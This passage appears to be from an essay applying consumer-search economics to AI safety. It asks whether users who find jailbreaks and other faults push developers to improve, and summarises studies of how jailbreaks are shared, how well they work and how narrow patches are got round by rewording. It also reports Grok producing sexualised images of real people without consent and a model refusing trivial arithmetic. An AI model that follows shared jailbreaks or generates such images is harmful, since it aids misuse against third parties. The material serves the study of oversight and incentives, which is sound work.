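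### When friends report on more than price

Friends also tell each other whether a dishwasher is noisy. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models a market where buyers check whether a product suits them before paying, and later buyers learn from the results. AI agents that shop for customers prompted the work, but the model applies to any technology that changes how buyers search.

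Lucier and colleagues use the example of hiring a caterer. A customer can check in advance whether the caterer is free on the day and can cook for a guest with an allergy, but finds out how the food tastes only at the party. Later customers use the record of earlier checks and purchases to decide which caterers to contact. If a good caterer gets a few bad results early on, customers may stop trying it, so no new results correct the impression.

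Lucier and colleagues proved that, with prices held fixed, cheaper checks improve long-run learning in the market and leave buyers better off. The effect of checks that reveal more before purchase depends on how much detail later buyers receive. In a version of the model where one payment covers all the checks, more thorough checking helps buyers if later buyers see the result of each check. But if they see only whether a caterer passed or failed overall, it can make both learning and buyers' welfare worse. A caterer that was fully booked then looks the same as one that couldn't handle the allergy, and customers may give up on a business that would have suited them.

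Lucier and colleagues also let sellers set their own prices. Among sellers of the same type, cheaper checks never left buyers worse off in the equilibrium they studied, whereas they could in Atayev and Janssen's market. More informative checks could still hurt buyers by weakening competition, even when the information was accurate.

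## Can the same pressure act on the safety of an AI system?

Safety is one aspect of a product's quality. Economists have long asked whether informed buyers can keep quality up the way they keep prices down, and the findings on quality are less encouraging than those on prices.

### Informed buyers and quality

Schwartz and Wilde use an example to show how buyers who can judge quality may help those who can't. A shop has 100 customers for widgets, and half of them can tell a good widget from a bad one that looks the same. The shop would like to sell good widgets to these experts and bad ones, which cost it less, to everyone else at the same price, so it puts out 50 of each. The experts want only good widgets, but the other customers choose blindly, so half of them pick good ones too. Customers now want 75 good widgets and the shop has only 50, so some experts go to a competitor. If the shop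 puts out 75 good widgets, the blind choosers take more of them and demand rises to about 88. Schwartz and Wilde expected shops to end up specialising, with some selling only good widgets and others selling only bad ones at a lower price.

If everyone on the same plan gets the same model, a chatbot developer is even less able to separate expert customers from the rest. Any improvement it makes to keep the experts also reaches the other users.

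The share of informed shoppers needed to keep prices down depends on sellers' costs. Schwartz and Wilde consider a clothes dryer that costs $200 to supply, plus another $200 per sale towards fixed costs such as rent. Competition has brought the price down to $400, though buyers would pay $500. A shop that raised its price to $500 would have $300 per dryer for fixed costs, but it would lose the customers who compare prices. It would break even only if two thirds of its customers stayed. So if more than a third of buyers compare prices, no shop gains by charging more.

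Varian's model has no such threshold. Schwartz and Wilde's has one partly because each shop can serve only a limited number of customers efficiently. An AI developer can usually add users more easily than a shop can add customers, so the gradual pressure in Varian's model probably fits AI developers better.

Schwartz and Wilde accepted that checking a contract clause takes more effort than checking a price, and that people who compare prices may ignore the small print. They would presume that sellers were exploiting a fine-print clause, even in a market with competitive prices, if more than a third of the buyers who compared prices ignored the terms. But they also described a case where competition over terms began without government help. In the late 1950s, American carmakers wrote their standard warranty in small print and dense legal language, but in the 1960s they began to compete extensively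 on warranty coverage.

Decades later, Bakos and colleagues (2014) measured how many people read such terms by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

In their 2009 working paper, Bakos and colleagues asked whether so few readers could influence a seller. They estimated what it would cost a software company to promise buyers maintenance and support, and found that the company would do better to refuse, even if every informed buyer then went elsewhere. They thought this would probably hold even if ten to a hundred times as many buyers were informed.

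AI failures are easier to understand than licence agreements, and users share them with each other. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle for buyers was reading and understanding the licence, since they could find it online with almost no effort. A screenshot of a ridiculous answer takes seconds to understand. The study also counted only people who opened the licence themselves, not those who heard about it from others. If two buyers in 1,000 read it and each told 100 different people, about a fifth of the market would know what it said.

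But knowing about a problem might not change what people buy. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that software shoppers who read the licence were just as likely to buy the product however one-sided its terms were. They may have thought the clauses would never affect them, or that rival companies' terms were no better. People who read about a chatbot's failure could react the same way.

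### When informed buyers protect others and when they profit from them

An externality is an effect of people's choices on others who had no say in them. Armstrong calls it a "search externality" when everyone is better off if more buyers are informed, and a "ripoff externality" when everyone is worse off. The ripoff case usually arises when uninformed buyers pay extra charges that keep the basic price low for all. Armstrong's examples concern add-ons such as printer ink, but most of the analysis also applies to quality that only some buyers can judge in advance, with low quality in place of an expensive add-on.

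Suppose two companies sell printers and their ink. Some buyers consider the price of both when they choose a printer, while the rest forget about ink until they need it. When ink costs nothing to make and a monopolist would charge £50 for it, Armstrong's formula gives a price of £47 if 10 percent of buyers think ahead, £33 if half do, and £9 if 90 percent do. The sellers make up for cheaper ink by charging more for printers, so their profits stay the same. Buyers still gain because they can afford to print as much as they want.

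The result changes if informed buyers can avoid the extra charge without leaving the seller. Suppose a product costs £20 to supply, and uninformed buyers pay a £10 charge on top of the basic price that informed buyers know how to avoid. Competition lowers the basic price until sellers only break even. If half of buyers are informed, the basic price is £15 and uninformed buyers pay £25 in total. If 90 percent are informed, these amounts rise to £19 and £29.

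Armstrong gives British bank accounts as a real example. In 2006, charges for unauthorised overdrafts made up about 30 percent of the banks' revenue from current accounts. About three quarters of customers paid none, while 1.4 million paid more than £500 each. Customers who avoid the charges have a reason to oppose limits on them, since the charges help pay for everyone's free banking.

Expert users of a chatbot could be in either position. A lawyer who has to look up every citation to find the false ones would prefer a more accurate system, and switching to one would put pressure on the developer she left to improve. Another lawyer may know never to ask a chatbot for citations. If the developer saves money on accuracy and charges a lower subscription fee, this lawyer pays less while others suffer from the errors, and he has no reason to leave. Experts therefore protect other users best from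 faults that the experts can't avoid themselves.

A few informed buyers can also make things worse for everyone. Suppose buyers who can't see the price of ink try to guess it from the price of the printer. Once some buyers check ink prices, a cheap printer suggests expensive ink, because a seller that attracts people with a cheap printer has less need to attract the checkers with cheap ink. The other buyers become less eager for cheap printers, so sellers can charge more for printers. In Armstrong's example, the overall price, after subtracting the benefit buyers get from the ink, rises from £62.50 when nobody checks to £71 when half do, then falls to £50 when everyone does.

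### What happens when friends pass on news of quality

*Word-of-mouth communication and search* (Campbell, Leister and Zenou, 2020) models a market where friends tell each other which products are good. Each new buyer asks friends who bought earlier. She buys a good product that one of them found, or picks a seller at random if none of them found one. Good sellers have higher costs or better opportunities elsewhere, so they enter the market only if recommendations bring them enough extra customers.

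Bad sellers depend on buyers whose friends can't help them. Suppose every seller is good, but 10 percent of buyers have no friends to ask. If a bad seller entered, it would sell only to its share of that 10 percent, which is a tenth of what each good seller sells. It would enter only if a tenth of the profit were enough. In general, Campbell and colleagues found that bad sellers have a smaller share of the market when people have more friends, and when the number of friends varies less from person to person.

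The outlook is worse if asking friends takes effort. It is then always possible for a market to have only bad sellers, since nobody bothers to ask when there are no good products to hear about. Nor would anyone bother to ask if all sellers were good, so bad sellers could move in and the market could never stay that way. If asking is easy enough, good and bad sellers can coexist, but buyers still ask less than would be best for them as a group.

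Talk can also help a seller by making more people aware of its product. *Product Policy in Markets with Word-of-Mouth Communication* found that when talk has this effect, more of it can lead sellers to make either better or worse products, depending partly on whether the pattern of communication also changes. A widely shared jailbreak might similarly introduce a chatbot to people who had never heard of it.

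### How a safety flaw differs from a price

A buyer knows what she paid, but a chatbot user may never find out that an answer was wrong. Schwartz and Wilde thought that repeated use largely solved this problem for goods such as milk, because people soon learn which brand they like. They also noted that no model of search covered qualities that buyers may never be able to judge, such as whether a car really needed the repair they paid for. Chatbot users can soon learn whether they like a chatbot's speed and tone, but they may never be able to judge its answers on a subject they don't know.

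It may be enough for some users to be able to judge a chatbot's answers. A chemist who spots a mistake that a pupil would miss can post a correction for the pupil to read. But the post needs to say what went wrong. In Lucier and colleagues' model, buyers who heard only that a caterer had failed a check could avoid one that would have suited them. Readers who hear only that a chatbot "failed" may likewise avoid both one that invented a fact and one that refused a dangerous request.

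News about one developer doesn't let users compare it with another. In Atayev and Janssen's market, free-riders lower prices only when they have heard about both sellers. Someone who reads that ChatGPT invented a source doesn't learn whether Gemini invents fewer, and may reasonably assume all chatbots have the same problem. News about a single seller is enough in Campbell and colleagues' market, but that news is a recommendation. A buyer who hears a warning learns which seller to avoid, but not which one to choose instead.

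This difficulty is smaller for AI than for most products, because anyone can paste the same question into a second chatbot in less than a minute. If they publish both answers, readers can compare the two systems without testing them themselves, although a single pair of answers could still mislead them.

A seller can always cut its price, but no developer can yet remove every jailbreak. *Search Costs and Risky Investment in Quality* (Fishman and Levy, 2011) models sellers that can raise their chances of making a good product but can't be certain of success, such as a restaurant that buys the most expensive ingredients, which turn out to be contaminated. In the model, each buyer sees one seller's price and quality for free and pays a search cost to see each of the others. If that cost is high, lowering it encourages sellers to invest in quality. If it is already low, lowering it further can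 discourage them.

When comparing products is already easy, buyers refuse the worst ones, so a seller that doesn't invest and ends up with one earns nothing from it. A seller that invests may still end up with a middling product, and it has to charge less for it as buyers find it easier to look for the best. Making comparison even easier therefore makes investing less profitable. Fishman and Levy describe their result as consistent with a study by Ater and Orlov, which found that flights from areas with more internet access were less punctual. However, those areas could also differ in many other ways.

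Despite their result, comparison can still be useful where perfection is out of reach. In their model, easier search always encourages investment if there are only two levels of quality, even when investing doesn't guarantee success. A developer can also attract users who compare systems by making its own safer than its rivals', even if it isn't perfect, just as a shop can win customers by charging £1 less. But users must be able to see the difference. If they hear only that every system has been broken, a developer gains no users by making its own take three days to break instead of three minutes.

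Developers can also respond to publicity without making the system much safer. A supermarket that lowers the price of bread helps everyone who buys it, but a developer that blocks only the published wording of a jailbreak leaves reworded versions usable. Schwartz and Wilde describe a comparable problem with contracts. If a court bans one harsh clause in a market where few buyers compare terms, sellers can shift the same costs to buyers through a different clause.

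Probers can respond to a narrow repair by rewording the jailbreak and publishing it again. If they do so often enough, a general repair may cost the developer less than many narrow ones. This works only if the new post reaches the users who heard about the original problem. Many of them may have read that the developer fixed it, and a new version of an old jailbreak may attract less attention.

### Harm to people who are not customers

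The case for relying on informed buyers assumes that the product mainly affects the people who buy it. Schwartz and Wilde argued that a competitive market offers the prices and terms that best suit consumers. Their argument doesn't cover harm to anyone else, such as the victim of a scam written by a chatbot.

Better information about harm to third parties may not reduce that harm, and could increase it. Suppose that each year a safeguard costs each of a million users £1 in needless refusals and prevents £5 million of fraud against other people. The safeguard does £4 million more good than harm, but a user who considers only her own interests would choose a system without it. If more users learned which developer had the safeguard, more of them would leave that developer.

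Many users could become victims of fraud, but moving to a safer chatbot does not by itself protect them, because fraudsters can keep using the other one. A user's move protects her only if it helps persuade the developer to change, and one departure among millions is very unlikely to do that. In contrast, a shopper who switches to a cheaper supermarket saves money even if the other supermarket never lowers its prices.

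Users who quit a chatbot out of concern for victims bear any inconvenience themselves, while strangers benefit. Someone who has built her work around one chatbot may disapprove of its developer and still decide that switching is too much trouble.

Organisations that buy AI for other people have stronger reasons to act. A school that gives its pupils a chatbot has to deal with angry parents if one pupil uses it to make a fake nude picture of another. Unlike the victim, the school is the buyer, and it may choose a safer chatbot next time. That choice doesn't affect pupils who use a different service at home.

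### When some users want less safety

Some people who hear about a jailbreak will prefer a safer system, while others will look for the one that refuses least. The two-seller formula from Varian's model can show how these groups offset each other. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose two developers charge the same fee and differ only in how safe their systems are. Let p be the amount per user that a developer saves by skimping on safety, and let v be the most it could save before all users rejected the product. A share a of all users learn how safe both systems are and choose the safer one, while a share b learn the same thing and choose the less safe one. The remaining users split evenly between the developers, either because they heard nothing or because the information made no difference to them.

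If F(p) is the probability that a developer skimps by p or less, a developer that saves p per user earns on average

p[(1 − a − b)/2 + a(1 − F(p)) + bF(p)].

The terms in the square brackets count the developer's half of the users who don't react, the safety-minded users it wins if its rival skimps more, and the users it wins by being laxer than its rival. A developer that skimps as much as possible wins all the users who want a lax system and none who want a safe one, so it earns

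v(1 − a + b)/2.

As before, the two amounts must be equal. Solving for F(p) gives the same result as in Varian's model, with a − b in place of the share of buyers who compare prices:

average skimping = hv ln(1 + 1/h), where h = (1 − a + b)/(2(a − b)).

Each user who moves to the laxer system therefore cancels out one who moves to the safer system. In every row of the table, 30 percent of users hear the news:

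| Choose the safer system (a) | Choose the laxer system (b) | Difference (a − b) | Average skimping, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 72% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 6% | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| 15% | 15% | 0% | 100% |

If 20 percent of the people who heard the news choose the safer system (6 percent of all users) and 10 percent choose the laxer one (3 percent of all users), the rest ignore the news, and developers skimp on safety almost as much as if nobody had heard it. If at least as many people choose the laxer system as the safer one, the pressure towards safety disappears and both developers skimp as much as they can.

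The illustration assumes that everyone who reacts knows how safe both systems are, that each developer offers all its users the same system, and that developers get whatever level of safety they pay for. It also leaves out laws and the developers' own concern about harm. People who have heard about only one system count as not reacting, so a and b are smaller than the number of people who have read a viral post.

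Another assumption is that the developer profits only from skimping. If each user also brings in a further profit equal to v, the developer loses more when a user leaves, and average skimping in the first row falls from 72 to 44 percent of the maximum. If the developer instead loses half of v on each user before counting the saving from skimping, as it might on a free plan, average skimping rises to 86 percent. Users who pay well therefore have much more influence than users who cost the developer money.

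The formula also treats safety as a single scale, on which pleasing one group means disappointing the other. But many people who complain about refusals don't want dangerous help. A nurse may need to know how much of a drug is fatal, and a novelist may want a convincing murder scene. A developer that learned to help them while still refusing a poisoner could keep both the users who want fewer refusals and those who want more safety. As developers get better at telling such requests from dangerous ones, b gets smaller.

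### Predictions for each kind of finding

User pressure should be strongest on faults that hurt the user, such as inventing facts, because almost nobody prefers a chatbot with these faults. If users can compare how often different systems invent facts, this pressure should lead developers to make their systems more accurate for everyone, especially where paying customers are likely to notice errors. Pressure should be weaker on faults that experts learn to avoid, since experts can keep using the system without being harmed. It should also be weaker on flattery, because a user who enjoys praise may move to the chatbot that gives more of it, even though the flattery harms her.

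News of a jailbreak mainly drives away businesses that fear embarrassment and people who worry about misuse, and it attracts people who want what the safeguards block. Few ordinary users are likely to leave, and use of the system may even increase. Developers that respond to user pressure will probably put more effort into protecting products for businesses than free chatbots, and will often block only the version of a jailbreak that people are sharing. If a developer makes expensive general repairs to a free product whose users don't object to jailbreaks, it probably has another motive, such as fear of regulation or concern about the harm itself.

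Users are likely to discipline developers least for harm to third parties. News of such harm gives most users no selfish reason to leave, and it may attract people who want to do the same thing to someone else. User pressure should matter mainly when the victims are close to the developer's customers, as when a school buys a chatbot for its pupils, or when many users are angry enough to leave on a stranger's behalf. Otherwise, the theory predicts that a developer whose image generator produces fake nudes will keep its users while the victims complain, and will change the product only when a court, a regulator, a business partner or its own staff gives it a reason to.

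## Who probes deployed AI systems, and how far do their findings travel?

All these predictions assume that some users look for faults and that others learn what they find. Researchers have used surveys, chat logs and forum archives to measure parts of this process, mostly for jailbreaks.

### How many people try

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. A chatbot had refused a request from about 42 percent of them, and two thirds of those people (231, or just over a quarter of the sample) had then tried to get the answer anyway. Since 36 percent of the adults they first contacted used a chatbot weekly, roughly one UK adult in ten had tried to get past a refusal. A far smaller share of the software shoppers whom Bakos and colleagues tracked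 opened a licence agreement.

However, the survey counted any attempt to overcome a refusal, even by someone who would never call it a jailbreak. One participant wanted a gory scene for their book, and another knew the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. People were about equally likely to try for entertainment, to explore what the system could do, or to get particular information. The survey covered attempts and motives, but not whether people told anyone what they found.

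Chat logs give lower figures because most people who try a jailbreak also have many ordinary conversations. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. They counted a jailbreak as successful when software rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic, which happened in 1.6 percent of conversations. They counted another 3.3 percent, in which only the user's messages were rated toxic, as failed attempts. This definition includes rude replies to users who swear, and it may miss dangerous instructions obtained through polite requests.

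In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method on about 19,700 chat requests from one of the same collections. They ran each request through another model and read the 1,200 that produced toxic answers. They found 54 jailbreaks, about 3 per 1,000 requests. The true number could be higher, since they didn't read requests that produced harmless answers.

Probing also seems to take little skill. Creo and colleagues found that the conversations they classed as jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary ones, even in collections from testing events at the hacker conference DEF CON. This may be partly because their definition of a jailbreak includes plain rudeness. In the one collection they could follow over time, the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of model updates, but users' messages stayed about as toxic.

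Some people probe because they enjoy it. PsyPost reports on a *PLOS One* study that interviewed 28 people who deliberately try to make language models fail, and that describes their motives as curiosity and creativity. Unlike the buyers in Atayev and Janssen's market, someone who probes for fun has no reason to leave the work to a friend, so a shortage of probers is less of a danger for AI than a shortage of searchers is for shops.

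### What people shared in ChatGPT's first year

Far fewer people publish what they find. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts (the texts that users give a chatbot) that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including Reddit forums, groups on the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly from the labels that users had given them.

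These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of them (79 percent) shared only one. Shen and colleagues concluded that amateurs did most of the sharing. But 28 accounts, 3.5 percent of the total, kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They contributed nine each on average, or roughly 18 percent of all the jailbreaks. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks in three Discord groups over 250 days, and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

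Many of the prompts revealed little about a system's safeguards in general. Piet and colleagues checked jailbreaks from the data that Shen and colleagues had released, and kept only about a third as general-purpose, meaning that a user could combine them with any harmful request. Many of the others were long stories meant to get sexual content out of weakly protected models. A reader of one of those stories would learn little about whether the same system would help a fraudster.

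Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three quarters came from websites. The researchers believe that users had begun to package jailbreaks with models as a ready-made service on these websites, and that the older forums increasingly served to promote them.

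Most jailbreaks didn't spread widely. The researchers grouped jailbreak prompts with similar wording into 131 clusters, and about 91 percent of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and two sources, and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

Some very effective jailbreaks stayed obscure. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Their suggestion that people spread the jailbreaks that worked and dropped the rest therefore can't be the whole explanation. A developer that watched only the most popular posts would have missed some of the worst weaknesses.

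Some users also tried to stop jailbreaks from spreading. One cluster of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The users sharing them had asked each other not to post them on public platforms, where the developer might notice them. A jailbreak may stop working once too many people know about it, whereas a driver can tell the whole street about cheap petrol without raising its price.

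Some jailbreaks stayed both public and effective for months. Shen and colleagues found five that succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days. They also tested prompts from the larger clusters on three versions of GPT-3.5, using questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's rules restricted:

| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Questions answered without a jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak | Success of the best jailbreak |
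|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The model answered so many questions without a jailbreak partly because the categories included legal and financial advice. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. Small changes to the wording raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 48 percent to as much as 86 percent, so the safeguard was fairly narrow. The timing suggests that OpenAI had learned about the shared prompts, but it doesn't show whether the company found them on forums, in its own chat logs or through researchers.

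### Newer measurements

Votes on the website Jailbreak Chat indicate which findings users preferred. The site's founder, whom Fortune (2023) interviewed, collected jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums and let visitors vote on how well they worked. Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to follow the votes on 76 jailbreaks between February and December 2023. New favourites overtook old ones during that period.

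Votes don't measure how many people used a jailbreak. To simulate daily use, Piet and colleagues assumed that half of users choose by total votes and half by how fast a jailbreak is gaining votes. They combined this simulation with other data to test a program that detects jailbreaks. After training on the first month's examples, the program missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Much of what users shared late in the year must therefore have resembled what was already circulating at the start, although the simulation's reliance on past votes may exaggerate this.

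More recently, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025 for *PrompTrend*. Discord supplied 43 percent, Reddit 31 percent, the code-sharing site GitHub 18 percent and security forums 8 percent. The researchers tested 71 altered versions of each prompt on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0 percent of the tests produced harmful content, while 53 percent ended in a refusal and 45 percent in an ambiguous or partial answer. Prompts from Discord produced harmful content most often, in 2.8 percent of tests.

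The 2 percent is the share of tests that succeeded, so a larger share of prompts may have worked in at least one version. A prompt that worked in one version and failed in the other 70 would have failed almost 99 percent of its tests. The figure can't be compared directly with the 69 percent from early 2023, because the two teams tested prompts differently. But it does suggest that by 2025 someone who adapted a jailbreak from a forum would usually have failed. A reader who tries one version and fails may conclude that the system is safe, even if another would have worked.

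The places where people share jailbreaks have also changed. Reddit banned its main jailbreak forum in December 2025, as PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. Open Measures, which monitors online threats, found that people discover jailbreaks on the anonymous forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. The researcher behind the findings added that people promote jailbreaks on X, but called this a subjective impression. The security company Bitsight saw jailbreak activity in forums, Telegram channels and direct messages between July 2025 and July 2026, Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*.

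Someone who sells a jailbreak has a reason to keep it from people who haven't paid. If more of the trade has moved to private messages and paid channels, free-riders will hear less of what probers find, even if probers are as active as before.

Reports like these suggest where sharing happens but not how much, and researchers still rely on the 2023 figures. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), for example, cites "131 jailbreak communities" on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. That number comes from Shen and colleagues, who used "communities" to mean clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people.

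### How users investigate other faults

Users also find faults without trying to bypass safeguards. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Hong Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) is named for the way people notice and investigate harmful behaviour in systems they use every day. It argues that users can find problems that organised audits miss, even without understanding the algorithm. *WeAudit* (2025) notes that users of image generators often find biases that expert auditors miss.

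Having many people test a generative system helps because users can ask it for almost anything. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that no fixed group of auditors can cover every possible request. It also describes a burden on volunteers, who have to think up harmful content themselves instead of reviewing existing examples. Ordinary users who come across a fault while doing something else avoid that burden.

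*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets about four systems, none of them a chatbot, to study who does the work in these audits. Twitter's photo-cropping tool seemed to favour white faces, and the app Portrait AI made people of colour look white. The Apple Card seemed to give husbands more credit than their wives. The fourth, ImageNet Roulette, was an art project that labelled people's photos, often offensively, to expose bias in a widely used set of images.

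| Case | People who tweeted | Share who tweeted more than once | Most common type of tweet | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 10,160 | 6% | Emotional reactions (69%) | Twitter apologised and later dropped the tool |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,286 | 14% | Evidence (52%) | About 600,000 images disappeared from the set |
| Portrait AI | 1,226 | 10% | Evidence (73%) | The app's description gained an apology |
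| Apple Card | 1,687 | 13% | Passing on news and information (85%) | A New York regulator investigated |

Very few people tried to work out what caused the problem. Tweets that proposed an explanation or a test made up about 6 percent of the total in the Twitter case and less than 1 percent in the others. Evidence was more common, but much of it came from people who posted their own portrait or photo, sometimes without meaning to investigate anything.

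The people who tweeted most rarely reached the most readers. Li and colleagues listed the ten accounts with the most tweets in each case and the ten with the most likes and retweets. For ImageNet Roulette, Portrait AI and the Apple Card, only one account appeared in both lists. In the Apple Card case, the ten accounts with the most likes and retweets typically had about 123,000 followers, while other participants typically had fewer than 150.

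Li and colleagues believe that many individual tweets together drew journalists' attention and so led to changes. Portrait AI fits this account, since it drew few news articles and involved no celebrities, and its developer had promised a fix but not delivered it when the paper was written. But four cases chosen for their visibility can't establish what caused the changes. Portrait AI also seems to have had a single developer, who may have been less able to fix the problem than a large company.

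A finding can also spread widely without being right. The software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained about the Apple Card on 7 November 2019, and the New York regulator announced an investigation two days later. The regulator eventually found no unlawful discrimination and blamed the trouble on a badly managed launch. Some users still disagreed, as did a journalist who thought the regulator's methods were too weak. Most people who read the complaint couldn't judge for themselves because they couldn't see how the bank set credit limits.

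### Who hears about it

Other probers are the most obvious audience for a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues found 183 accounts that had posted jailbreaks in Reddit's dedicated forum, which had about 13,500 members, so far more people could read jailbreaks than posted them. Commenters often discussed whether a jailbreak worked, so readers did some checking for each other. But people who join a jailbreak forum are among the least likely to leave a developer because its safeguards are weak.

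Ordinary users saw much less. Reddit's main ChatGPT forum had 2.3 million members, but the researchers found only 176 jailbreaks among its 163,549 posts, or about one in 930. Even a regular reader could easily have missed them. Membership is also a poor measure of readership, since many members rarely visit and many people read without joining.

Journalists can bring a finding to people who would never look for it. Fortune covered Jailbreak Chat in April 2023, when the founder's own newsletter had several thousand followers. In the Apple Card case, Li and colleagues suggest that heavy press coverage explains why so many tweets shared information instead of offering new evidence. But someone who reads a news article about jailbreaks may learn only that chatbots can be jailbroken, and not which one is hardest to jailbreak.

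Testers can also report their findings directly to the developer. Shen and colleagues reported theirs to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only the research group LMSYS had acknowledged the report when they submitted their paper. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, large technology companies now invite outside users to test their systems. This may speed up repairs, but if the company keeps the results to itself, other users learn nothing that would make them leave.

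### Friends and followers

In Atayev and Janssen's model, news spreads between friends, and news of AI faults could spread the same way. If one adult in ten has tried to get past a chatbot's refusal, as the British survey suggests, then someone with ten randomly chosen friends has a 65 percent chance that at least one of them has tried. Private conversation could therefore spread a lot of news, but it leaves few records for researchers to count.

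Too few people publish jailbreaks for most users to hear about them from a friend who does. Grosse and Ebert note that ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in its first two months. If the 803 accounts in the 2023 study belonged to 803 different people among 100 million users, someone with ten randomly chosen friends would have about a 1 in 12,500 chance of knowing one of them. The study covered only some of the places where people share jailbreaks, but even 100 times as many contributors would raise the chance to only about 1 in 125.

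Most people who hear about a published finding must therefore learn of it from a stranger. A few probers can be enough if an account with a large following repeats what they found, whereas in the price model a market with too few searchers stops working. The 11,323 tweets about Twitter's cropping tool received almost 700,000 likes. But if popular accounts ignore even a serious finding, hardly anyone will hear about it.

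In Atayev and Janssen's model, buyers do best when well-connected people do the searching. Such people did some of it in the Apple Card and ImageNet Roulette cases. Hansson and Kate Crawford, one of the artists behind ImageNet Roulette, started their respective cases and ranked in the top two for both the number of tweets and the response they received, but most probers have no such following.

Even a finding that reaches millions of people may not help them choose between developers. Shen and colleagues found that almost 93 percent of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website where users had to name the model each jailbreak was for, were for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Someone who reads ten posts about ChatGPT still can't compare it with other developers' models, and so is in the same position as a captive buyer.

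In 2023, hearing about a second developer might not have helped much either. The best jailbreaks for ChatGPT also succeeded 91 percent of the time against Google's PaLM 2, so a reader would have learned mainly that both were weak. By 2025 the differences were larger. The share of Gasmi and colleagues' tests that produced harmful content ranged from 0.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and few of the altered versions worked well against both companies' models. Users who wanted a safer system could have learned something from that comparison, but a forum post about a single jailbreak wouldn't have included it.

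Some tools make such comparisons easier. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes one, MIRAGE, which shows users the results from several image generators side by side. A user who notices bias in one image can then see whether the other generators' images share it.

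## Do users leave when they hear of a harm?

News of a fault puts commercial pressure on a developer only if some users leave or might leave. The best evidence on whether they do comes from companies that estimate app use from samples of phones. These companies tracked app use during two disputes in early 2026, one over Grok's fake nudes and the other over OpenAI's contract with the US military.

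### Grok's growth during the image scandal

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Some of the images showed minors. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of such images an hour. The harm fell mainly on people other than the users who requested the images.

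Grok's audience grew. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites estimates from the app-data company Apptopia that Grok's share of daily US users of chatbot apps rose from 12.0 percent in December to 15.2 percent in January. Downloads rose from around 500,000 a day in late December to almost a million in early January, as the story broke.

A higher January figure of 17.8 percent, up from 14 percent, appears in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), which also used Apptopia's data. The difference is almost certainly a matter of arithmetic. Reuters' shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. In the figures that Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, published for Apptopia itself, the same three apps add up to 85.7 percent. Dividing each share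 by 85.7 percent gives Reuters' numbers, apart from a small rounding difference:

| App | Share of all chatbot apps, January 2026 (Blacker) | Divided by 85.7% | Share according to Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 17.7% | 17.8% |

So 15.2 percent is Grok's share of the whole app market, and 17.8 percent is its share among the three largest apps.

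Grok might have grown without the scandal. The April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that its share was already rising from 8 percent in September. However, the share grew by about 1.3 percentage points a month up to December, then by 3.2 points in January alone. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer told Reuters that he suspected Grok grew mainly because of promotion on X, which gives Grok a place in its navigation bar and includes premium access to it in some subscriptions. But promotion on X can't easily explain growth among people who don't use X, and the share of Grok users who also used X fell from 63 to 46 percent over three quarters, according to Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026).

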